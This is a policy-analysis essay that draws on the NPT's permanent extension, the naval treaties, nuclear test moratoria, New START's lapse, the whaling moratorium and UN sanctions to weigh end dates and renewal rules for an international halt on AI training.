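The 2000 conference is the best evidence against the claim that the non-nuclear states lost their only leverage when the treaty became permanent. Two years earlier, seven states, including South Africa, Mexico, Egypt and Sweden, had formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for disarmament. In private talks with a Norwegian moderator, they obtained an "unequivocal undertaking" from the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. The 1995 text had called elimination an "ultimate" goal, so the coalition won a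 stronger commitment five years after non-nuclear states gave up the power to end the treaty. A contributor to PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension and Prospects for the NPT 2026* credits permanence with making the agreements of 2000 and 2010 possible, but that is harder to show, because we know only that they came afterwards.

Keeping the nuclear powers to these agreements proved difficult. One of the thirteen steps called for preserving and strengthening the ABM Treaty, but the United States withdrew from it two years later. In 2005, the Bush administration did not want delegates to judge it by the commitments of 2000. In 2010, the parties agreed on what to do next but not on how well they had done so far. A note in the 2010 document, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), makes the conference president responsible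 for its account of past performance.

The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, presented a first draft early to leave more time for negotiation and eventually cut it from 13 pages to eight. The last version said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran refused to accept it and complained that language condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities had been dropped. On 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward for adoption. It was the first time that three conferences in a row had failed.

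The draft would have required little of the nuclear powers even if the parties had adopted it. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to strip out specific commitments on disarmament. A call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START was also dropped. But the other parties defeated an American attempt to remove support for the test ban treaty, and they won a provision for the next conference to discuss the nuclear powers' reports on their own conduct.

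Observers disagree about how much these failures have to do with disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Both explanations can be true, since a regional dispute can block a document that the nuclear powers have already weakened.

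The failures have done little harm to the governments that caused them. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", but Russia's foreign ministry did not regard it as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty still binds all 191 parties, and the next review conference will meet in 2031.

Reviews also failed when the treaty still had an end date. Two of the four held between 1975 and 1990 ended without a final declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. Four of the six since 1995 have failed. There have been too few conferences to tell from this difference whether permanence made reviews worse. Graham thinks they worked badly both before and after 1995, because governments held incompatible positions and all of them had to agree.

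### Would a rolling 25-year term have kept up the pressure?

The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which lobbied delegates in New York in 1995, wanted the treaty extended for limited periods, each conditional on clear progress towards disarmament. Dhanapala himself had favoured a rolling 25-year extension, according to Onderco and Nuti. With such an extension, the nuclear powers would have faced another decision in 2020. The parties would have decided by majority vote, so no nuclear power could have vetoed the result, as any of them can at a review conference.

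The nuclear powers made concessions on the test ban and on security guarantees just before the 1995 conference, which supports the argument that the non-nuclear states lost leverage when the treaty became permanent. When the former negotiators met in 2018, the Egyptian diplomat Nabil Fahmy complained that the five nuclear powers consistently refused to take on new obligations at reviews. His Russian counterpart, Grigory Berdennikov, replied that the guarantees had been a way of improving the atmosphere before the 1995 conference, not part of the review process. Fahmy said this confirmed what he had always thought.

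The non-nuclear states might have obtained more in 1995. The American government had been willing to consider legally binding guarantees against nuclear attack if it needed them to win the extension, but it never needed them. The concession may not have been available, though. Berdennikov said that China would not join, and that it would have been "just foolish" for the other four nuclear powers to bind themselves alone.

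Du Preez also questions whether permanence had enough votes. He says many Non-Aligned delegates signed Canada's resolution without instructions from their capitals, and most of the group would probably have voted for a renewable term. He cites a survey of conference statements that found only 63 to 73 states in favour of unconditional permanence. *A subtle call to greatness* similarly argues that the American delegation "outmanoeuvred" a large majority of the world's states. If this is right, the states without nuclear weapons gave up leverage that they had enough support to keep. But the delegates without instructions might have received them before a vote, and the United States was lobbying the capitals too.

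The timing weakens this argument, though, because the first 25-year term put little pressure on the nuclear powers until it was nearly over. Graham recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union kept a test ban and other steps out of the original NPT by promising to negotiate them at review conferences, and then never did so. If a second term had worked the same way, the pressure would have returned only in the late 2010s, too late to affect the US Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999 or the failed review of 2005.

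### The risks of threatening to end the treaty

States without nuclear weapons would have lost a great deal if the NPT had ended, because it restrained their neighbours as well as themselves. This was decisive for South Africa. At a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April 1995, Foreign Minister Nzo preferred a limited extension, but Deputy President Thabo Mbeki insisted the treaty was too important to put at risk. Fahmy, who describes himself as "not a big fan of the NPT", also thinks the world would be worse without it. Governments with this view could not easily threaten to let the treaty end.

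But the non-nuclear states could have made a less drastic threat, because a majority in 1995 could have chosen a shorter extension and kept the treaty in force while it waited for results. And if the United States had been certain that these states would never risk the treaty, it would have had much less reason to lobby them so hard.

Du Preez himself objects that the decision on renewing a fixed term would have come at the tenth review conference, in 2022, when renewal "may have been impossible". This seems too pessimistic, because Russia alone could not have prevented a renewal. Russia could block the conference's final document, which needed consensus, but Article X.2 required only a majority of the parties for an extension.

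Low attendance would have been more dangerous. With 191 parties, a vote to renew the treaty would have needed 96 in favor. Flatoff and Kimball count 130 states at the 2026 conference, so if no more had come to a renewal vote, nearly three quarters of those present would have had to support it. Under Indonesia's plan for automatic renewal, opponents would have needed the 96 votes, so absent states would have helped keep the treaty in force.

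Permanence may also have prevented hedging, in which a state prepares to build weapons in case the treaty ends. Belarus, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and gave them up, told the 1995 conference that the break-up of the Soviet Union could have been much worse without the NPT. It called indefinite extension "essential" and warned that similar situations might arise, according to a United Nations record (1995). American officials worried about Iraq and Iran, and about what Russia would do once a fixed period ran out.

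The evidence that states acted on these fears is mixed. Brazil joined the treaty in 1998, but Berdennikov was careful not to claim that permanence was the reason. India and Pakistan, which were not members, tested nuclear weapons the same year. Fahmy had heard from Indian colleagues that the NPT's permanence was one of India's reasons for testing openly. Most of the other former negotiators saw little connection and pointed to Indian nationalism. An earlier Indian government had already wanted to test in 1995. After 1995, one member, North Korea, left the treaty and built weapons, and another, Iran, enriched uranium to near weapons grade. A permanent treaty therefore doesn't rule out hedging, but nobody can say how many other states would have hedged if the treaty had been due to expire.

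Later judgements by participants are no more conclusive. Sven Jurschewsky, who ran Canada's campaign for permanence, says the effort to make reviews stricter "hasn't worked, and it's not likely to work". Abdul Minty, one of South Africa's negotiators, thinks developing countries have become less and less convinced that the NPT matters, and notes that governments no longer send senior figures to its meetings. The Japan Times' *NPT facing uncertain future* (2000) predicted that permanence would be "the beginning of its end". The treaty has survived the 26 years since, though with less authority.

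Nobody can know how the nuclear powers would have behaved under a renewable term. The war in Ukraine and the attacks on Iran might have happened anyway, and a renewal conference in 2022 could have turned into a dispute about Russia or Israel instead of a negotiation over disarmament. The record supports a narrower claim than the usual one. The states without nuclear weapons lost an occasional chance to bargain under majority rule, which had been valuable when the extension decision was close. They could still obtain promises at review conferences, but had little means of enforcing them.

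### How far this applies to an AI halt

The nuclear powers wanted the NPT to survive, and it restricted them relatively little because it let them keep their weapons for the time being. Other states could therefore threaten them with its loss. An AI halt would bind the strongest developers as well as weaker ones. If it lapsed, the United States and China would be best placed to start larger training runs, so a weaker state that refused to renew it might release the countries it most wanted to restrain. Its refusal would be a useful threat only if those powers wanted the halt to continue, for example because each feared what the other would build.

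Even if a halt limited training equally in every country, the leading countries would keep most of the advanced chips and the best existing models. Other states might ask for access to AI services or a share in safety research in return for joining. The history of the 1995 package is directly relevant to such a bargain. If these states made the halt permanent before they received what they had been promised, they could end up relying on reviews that the leading countries could block. A deadline for signing a further agreement would protect them only if the halt's continuation also depended on that agreement entering into force.

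## What happened when arms limits and test moratoria reached their end dates?

The NPT's parties had to decide only once how long it would last, and a majority could decide for everyone. Most other arms limits with end dates have bound two to five rival powers, each of which could refuse to continue. Some of these limits ended on their set dates, while governments kept observing others for years without a legal duty to.

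### The battleship-building halt, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 contained the nearest historical equivalent of a halt on AI training. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed not to start any new capital ships "until ten years from November 12, 1921", according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Capital ships were essentially battleships, defined as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns with a calibre above eight inches. The treaty made exceptions for Britain, which could build two new ships, and for France and Italy, which could start some from 1927.

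This building halt had its own end date. The treaty also limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and set a total for each fleet, and those limits ran until at least the end of 1936. If the parties had decided nothing, construction could have resumed in November 1931 within those limits.

The five powers extended their halt on building battleships a year and a half before it was due to end. In the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, they agreed to start no replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, although France and Italy could still build the ships that the earlier treaty had allowed them to start in 1927 and 1929. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to take nine existing ships out of service. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute links this success to the stock-market crash of October 1929, after which governments saw naval limits as the easiest way to cut spending.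 In Tokyo, Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to overcome opposition from his admirals. An attacker shot him six weeks after he won final approval, and he later died of his wounds.

Article 23 of the 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, ended the limits on 31 December 1936 and called for a conference in 1935 "to frame a new treaty". It did not allow the parties simply to extend the halt again. It kept the treaty's rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships in force "without limit of time".

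By 1934, Japan no longer accepted the Washington treaty's ratios, which limited its battleship tonnage to 60 percent of the American or British total. On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936, Japan gave notice. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Tokyo had asked the other powers to give notice jointly but all had refused, and that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Japanese designers nevertheless produced two dozen designs for new battleships between 1934 and 1936. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty and pointed out that two years remained for negotiation. Japan's notice came less than 13 years after the treaty was signed, although Finke places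 it at the end of a 24-year period.

Japan's notice ended the limits on the size of ships and fleets, which would otherwise have continued. The building halt would have expired at the end of 1936 even without it.

When the naval powers met in London in December 1935, Japan demanded the same upper limit for the three largest navies. It walked out on 15 January 1936. According to American testimony to the Senate, reproduced by ibiblio, every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to sign a new treaty that kept the old limits and ratios.

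The American and British governments were not desperate for a deal either. They expected to beat Japan in a naval race. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, neither Roosevelt nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, committed his prestige to the talks. When Japan walked out, the Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!" Congress had already approved more than a hundred new ships, and the end of the Washington treaty would also free the United States to fortify its Pacific islands.

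Britain, France and the United States signed a narrower treaty in March 1936 that limited the size of ships but not their number. Its text, held by the National Library of New Zealand, set an expiry date of 31 December 1942 and provided for another conference in 1941, but the Second World War began before either date.

British shipyards laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the halt ended. The Evening Post's *Two New Battleships* (1937) reported that work had begun "at the earliest possible moment". By July, Britain had started all five ships of the class, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS King George V (1939); Warship; Battleship*. The United States started its first new battleship that October, and in November Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which at 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit.

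The halt had kept the three largest navies from starting almost any new battleships for 15 years. It worked less well for the two smaller ones. Italy used its exception to start two battleships in 1934, and both exceeded the 35,000-ton limit while the treaty was still in force. The approaching end date cannot explain why the system collapsed, since Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations before it gave notice. But because the date was fixed, every navy knew when it could legally start building.

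### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first pause in nuclear testing was not based on a treaty. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. He said the suspension could continue year by year if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing and the negotiators made progress on inspection. Britain made a similar offer.

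All three governments tested heavily before the talks. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the talks opened. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and carried out its last two tests on 1 and 3 November, after the American suspension had begun. Eisenhower said that these two tests released the United States from its promise, but he kept to the suspension.

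In August 1959, Eisenhower extended the US moratorium on nuclear tests by two months, to the end of the year. The Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December, with no treaty agreed, Eisenhower announced that the United States would be free to test from 1 January 1960 but would give public warning before testing. The Atomic Energy Commission and the military were pressing him to resume.

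After the end date passed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still refrained from nuclear explosions for another 20 months, even though France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Their restraint now depended on three separate national policies, with no end date and no inspections.

The Soviet Union ended the test moratorium with almost no warning. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that testing would resume that autumn. The government announced the decision on 30 August and began testing on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States managed an underground test on 15 September but did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962.

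The Soviet Union resumed testing long after the American end date, so this episode does not prove that a moratorium fails when it lapses. It is stronger evidence that preparation matters, because the Soviet Union had secretly prepared a large test series while the United States had let much of its capacity for atmospheric tests run down. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. A year later he accepted the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which has unlimited duration. It bans only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states could readily detect from outside the testing country.

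### SALT I after its expiry

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 shows how long governments may observe a limit after it expires. It broadly froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines. Under Article VIII, it would expire on 3 October 1977, five years after it took effect, unless the two countries replaced it sooner with a more complete agreement. It had no renewal clause, but it committed both sides to continue negotiating.

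In May 1972, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, tried to give the end date more force. He formally told the Soviet side that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could justify American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which the two countries were about to sign. They did not reach such an agreement in that time, and the United States did not withdraw.

In late September 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union issued separate statements that they would do nothing inconsistent with the expiring SALT I limits while they negotiated SALT II. The American promise depended on similar Soviet restraint. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it and it never entered into force. Both countries then broadly observed the numerical limits of both agreements, although the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking some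 of the provisions.

The Soviet Union retired older missile submarines as it added new ones, and in 1985 the United States dismantled a Poseidon submarine to stay within the SALT limits. In May 1986, President Reagan announced that he would no longer base decisions about American forces on the SALT limits. That November, the United States exceeded a SALT II ceiling by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. The informal restraint had lasted nine years, nearly twice as long as the Interim Agreement's legal term.

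This was possible partly because each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines. The policy was also voluntary, so Reagan could end it without having to give notice, cite extraordinary events or withdraw from a treaty.

### The gap between START I and New START

START I, signed in 1991, required deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons and gave each side detailed inspection rights. It entered into force on 5 December 1994 for 15 years. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and the parties were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Article XVII required them to meet at least a year before expiry to consider extending the treaty for five years, and it allowed further five-year extensions after that.

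The United States and Russia did not extend START I. Russia found the inspection rules burdensome, and both governments preferred a new treaty. Serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2009, after Barack Obama took office, which was too late to finish before START I expired on 5 December. On 4 December, Obama and President Medvedev promised to keep working "in the spirit of the START Treaty". They signed New START the following April, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011.

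The two countries therefore had no treaty inspections of each other's long-range forces for exactly 14 months. They did not agree on a temporary arrangement to keep inspections going, and the American monitors stationed at a missile factory in Votkinsk, in central Russia, went home. Both countries were still bound by a short 2002 treaty, which required them to reduce their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012 but had no inspection provisions.

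Nobody used the gap for a large build-up, and the loss of inspections became one of the main arguments for Senate approval of New START. This was the most benign of these lapses. The governments had already agreed that they wanted a successor and had nearly finished its text when the old treaty expired.

### The last-minute extension of New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026) lists a third limit, of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The treaty's ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021 unless both governments agreed to use the five-year extension.

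In December 2019, President Putin offered to extend New START immediately and without conditions. The Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that would include China and cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refused to join. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American delegation photographed empty seats with Chinese flags to draw attention to China's absence.

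The deadline did produce some movement. By October, the United States had dropped its demand that China join immediately and was asking for a freeze on all American and Russian warheads. Russia offered a one-year freeze together with a one-year extension. The United States insisted on verifying the freeze, Russia refused, and the talks stalled before the American election.

Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire, and accepted a full five-year extension without the freeze. Russia's parliament approved the extension within days, and it took effect on 3 February, two days before the expiry date. Finke wrongly says it took effect a month before expiry.

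Supporters of a hard deadline can point to Russia's offer of October 2020, which went beyond anything in New START. But the approaching expiry did not get the two sides to agree on how to verify that offer. The treaty survived because the US presidency changed hands and Biden extended it. If the expiry date had been three weeks earlier, the treaty would have lapsed before he took office.

### New START's expiry in February 2026

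The treaty's inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and had not resumed when its single permitted extension ran out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023, Putin suspended Russian participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also accused the United States of wrongly leaving 101 launchers and bombers out of its totals. It promised to keep observing the numerical limits but stopped exchanging the data the United States needed to check this.

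In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after expiry if the United States did the same. Trump sounded receptive at first but never accepted. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the day before expiry that real arms control was impossible without China, whose arsenal was growing quickly. Russia maintained that any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that even if the United States and Russia "could have legally extended the treaty", doing so would not have benefited the United States. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) also quotes Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, as saying "We did lose something" about the treaty's end.

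The two governments had still not agreed on even an informal replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months during talks, but neither government publicly confirmed such a deal. The following week, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026).

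Six months after New START expired, Russia and the United States were not discussing a successor. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In November, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states, expressed regret that Russia's plan to preserve the limits had not gone ahead, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) reported that Putin, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen later that month on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This was a statement of intent that set no limit on warheads.

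Only a conditional Russian promise remains, and Putin's original offer covered just the year to February 2027. The United States has made no matching commitment. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they are much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile. So neither side can fully verify whether the other remains below the old limit of 1,550, and the absence of a visible build-up does not prove that both do.

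### A nine-month moratorium that became a conditional ban

The American test moratorium of 1992 was a national law, so Congress could set its terms without another country's consent. Russia and France had already suspended testing. President George H. W. Bush opposed the provision but signed it in October as part of a larger spending bill.

The law banned American nuclear tests for nine months, until 1 July 1993. From then until the end of September 1996, it allowed at most 15 tests, mainly to check the safety of weapons, and only after the president had reported to Congress. After that date, it banned all tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". This final ban had no end date, but a foreign test would lift it automatically.

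President Clinton never used the permitted tests. In July 1993, he extended the pause to September 1994, provided no other country tested. China tested that October, but he still renewed the pause twice more. By the time the conditional ban began, the United States had signed the comprehensive test ban treaty.

India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which met the law's condition for lifting the ban, but the United States did not resume testing. Its restraint now rested on presidential policy and on its signature of a treaty it had not ratified. In October 2025, Trump said he had ordered testing to begin again. His energy secretary then explained that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

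The law's stages protected the pause better than a simple nine-month term would have, because Congress did not have to pass a new law in 1993 to prevent unlimited testing. But conditions on foreign tests predicted American behaviour poorly. Clinton had his own condition in 1993 and ignored it when China tested, and the statutory condition made no practical difference in 1998.

### Two permanent treaties that ended

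The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. According to Finke, he argued publicly that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks" and that the Cold War situation behind it no longer existed.

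Putin called the American decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but did not describe it as a threat to Russia. During the notice period, the two countries concluded the short warhead treaty that later covered the gap after START I. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and two days later the United States broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska. Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. In 2018, Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

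The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It too had unlimited duration and a six-month withdrawal clause. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

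Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In December, his administration gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019, it gave formal notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its obligations, and Russia suspended its own the same weekend. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a cruise missile of the banned type. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did, but NATO governments dismissed the promise because they believed Russia had already deployed some. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025.

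Finke would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no state outside it could develop frontier systems, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty as a reason. That treaty is an awkward precedent, because any one signatory could end it for everyone by giving notice.

### Comparing the lapses with the withdrawals

| Limit | End date or exit | What happened then | What followed |
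|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship halt | November 1931, later end of 1936 | Extended in 1930, then lapsed | New keels the next day |
| Test moratorium | October 1959, later end of 1959 | Extended once, then lapsed | 20 months without tests by the three powers, then Soviet resumption |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 3 October 1977 | Lapsed | Informal restraint until 1986 |
| START I | 5 December 2009 | Lapsed | 14 months without inspections, then New START |
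| New START | 5 February 2021, later 5 February 2026 | Extended with two days left, then lapsed | Conditional Russian promise, no American one |
| US test law | 1 July 1993 | Moved to restricted testing, then a conditional ban | No nuclear tests, even after the condition for lifting the ban was met |
| ABM Treaty | None | American withdrawal, June 2002 | Work on interceptor silos two days later |
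| INF Treaty | None | American withdrawal, August 2019 | American missile test 16 days later |

End dates required governments to decide whether they wanted a limit to continue, but did not ensure that they agreed. When the test moratorium, SALT I and START I lapsed, the parties were still negotiating a successor, and they continued to show restraint for between 14 months and nine years. By contrast, Japan had left the naval talks before the building halt expired, and Russia and the United States were not negotiating when New START expired. With so few cases, the link between talks and restraint is only suggestive. Governments that want limits tend both to negotiate and to show restraint, so the talks may not have caused the restraint.

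The two permanent treaties that ended each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as START I or New START. Their unlimited duration may not be the reason, because governments may choose permanent terms for limits they already expect to want for a long time. Counting only permanent treaties that ended also understates how long such treaties last, since the Limited Test Ban Treaty has been in force since 1963.

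Fixed-term and indefinite treaties differ more reliably in what a government has to do to leave them. In 2026, the American government could let New START end by not agreeing to anything. To leave the ABM and INF treaties, which had no end date, it had to give six months' notice and state its reasons. It did so both times, and neither notice period led to a compromise that saved the treaty.

How quickly parties can act after expiry also matters for an AI halt. Britain started two battleships the day after the naval limits expired, but the first entered service only in December 1940, almost four years later. Other governments had time to see the ships being built and respond. A developer that already had enough chips could start a previously forbidden training run as soon as a halt lapsed and finish it within months, and its rivals might not be able to tell that run from work the halt had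 permitted in the same data centre.

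## What happens when a few states can block renewal or block lifting?

Each party to the naval and nuclear limits could end its own restraint by refusing to continue. Bodies with many members decide by vote, so a blocking minority can end a measure that expires unless renewed, or preserve one that stays in force until lifted.

The clearest comparisons come from the UN Security Council. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council has used this voting rule since 1965, but has given some sanctions an end date and others none. The International Whaling Commission and the European Union offer further comparisons under different voting rules.

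| Measure | If members decide nothing | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on commercial whaling | It continues | Just over a quarter of the members voting |
| UN sanctions on Iraq | They continue | One permanent member |
| UN sanctions on Mali | They end within a year | One permanent member |
| UN sanctions on North Korea | They continue | One permanent member |
| UN expert panel on North Korea | It ends within about a year | One permanent member |
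| EU sanctions on Russia | They end within six months | One member state |
| UN sanctions relief for Iran, after a formal complaint | It ends after 30 days | One permanent member |

### The whaling moratorium

Under the 1946 whaling convention (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946), the International Whaling Commission takes most decisions by a simple majority of members voting, but needs three quarters of them to change its schedule of catch limits. At first the three-quarters requirement helped the whaling countries. In 1973, an American proposal for a ten-year moratorium failed because it won a majority but not three quarters.

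In July 1982, the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, one vote more than the three-quarters majority it needed. The new paragraph, reproduced in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season on the high seas and the 1986 season along the coasts. It also committed the Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider setting other limits. The paragraph had no end date, although many governments regarded the moratorium as a pause. Lifting the ban would therefore also take a three-quarters majority, and the promised review could pass without changing anything.

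The review did bring some pressure to resume whaling. By 1992, the Commission's scientists had worked out a cautious method for calculating safe catches. Meeting in Glasgow that summer, the members kept the ban until at least the following April, in a compromise that seemed to bring limited hunting of minke whales closer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992). The next year, they declined to adopt the scientists' method, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. The members accepted the method in 1994 but refused to allow any catches until they agreed on inspection rules, which they have never done.

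Whaling countries considered this bad faith. But their opponents had a reasonable case for inspection, because Russian scientists revealed in the same period that Soviet fleets had killed more than 100,000 whales without reporting them. Once a measure continues by default, its supporters lose nothing by asking for further assurances, whether the assurances are necessary or only a way to delay.

The whaling countries came closest to controlling the Commission in 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, where a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32. It had no legal effect, because changing the schedule still required a three-quarters majority. In 2010, the Commission's chairman proposed letting Japan, Norway and Iceland hunt under agreed quotas for ten years in return for closer supervision. The members failed to agree on the plan, which met strong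 opposition even from bodies with no vote, such as the California Coastal Commission in *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010).

Japan tried again in Brazil in September 2018, with a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling and made it easier to change the schedule. The package lost by 41 votes to 27. If the moratorium had needed renewal that day and states had voted the same way, its supporters would have been ten votes short of the 51 needed. The vote was on a wider package, so these numbers are only a guide, but the moratorium has probably survived for years without enough support to adopt it again.

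The convention gave states that lost the vote several ways to avoid the whaling moratorium. A government that objects to a change in the schedule within a set period isn't bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, according to *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its own in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Norway and Russia have kept theirs, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland had missed its chance to object, so it left the Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation about the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

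Japan meanwhile hunted whales under a separate article of the convention that lets each government issue permits for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify, and Japan replaced it with another. Three months after losing the 2018 vote, Japan announced that it would leave the convention. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so the moratorium became more effective there.

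The default favoured the opponents of whaling, and the worldwide catch fell from more than ten thousand whales a year around 1980 to about two thousand or fewer. Depleted stocks and weak demand for whale meat explain some of that fall. The countries that continued whaling were mostly the ones with a whaling industry, whose compliance mattered most. An AI halt with a similar right of objection would be weaker still, because a handful of countries do nearly all frontier training and each would have a strong reason to object.

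### Iraq and the reverse veto

The Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under the ceasefire resolution of April 1991, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Every 60 days, the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq. Neither ban had an end date, and any permanent member could block the Council from agreeing that Iraq had complied.

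President George H. W. Bush said within weeks that he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq complied with its weapons obligations. By then, Russia, France and China wanted to ease the embargo. They could not do so without American consent, even if every other Council member agreed, and the regular reviews did not change that.

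The international lawyer David Caron called this problem the *reverse veto* in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. An ordinary veto prevents the Council from starting an action, while a reverse veto prevents it from ending or changing one already under way. A permanent member can often block the change without casting a vote, because other members have little reason to propose a resolution they know will fail.

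*Legitimacy, Collective Authority and Internet Governance* quotes a passage in which Caron says he wants institutions in general to deal "in the ordinary course of business" with whatever makes accusations of illegitimacy persuasive. The members that voted for the sanctions in 1990 did so to get Iraq out of Kuwait. Within a year, one government could keep them in place for a purpose the Council had never adopted. A state that expects this to happen has good reason to vote against the next set of sanctions, even if it agrees with their immediate aim.

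Caron proposed that the UN Security Council write a modified voting clause into each resolution that imposes sanctions. The clause might, for example, let any ten members end the sanctions over a permanent member's objection. This approach is attractive because the sanctions would still continue by default, but no single state could prolong them. The UN Charter requires the permanent members' agreement for a substantive decision, so a lawyer would have to argue that they gave it in advance, when they adopted the resolution. Abolishing the veto was not realistic, because a Charter amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members, and *Veto Power in the Security Council* (2013) counts only three amendments in sixty years.

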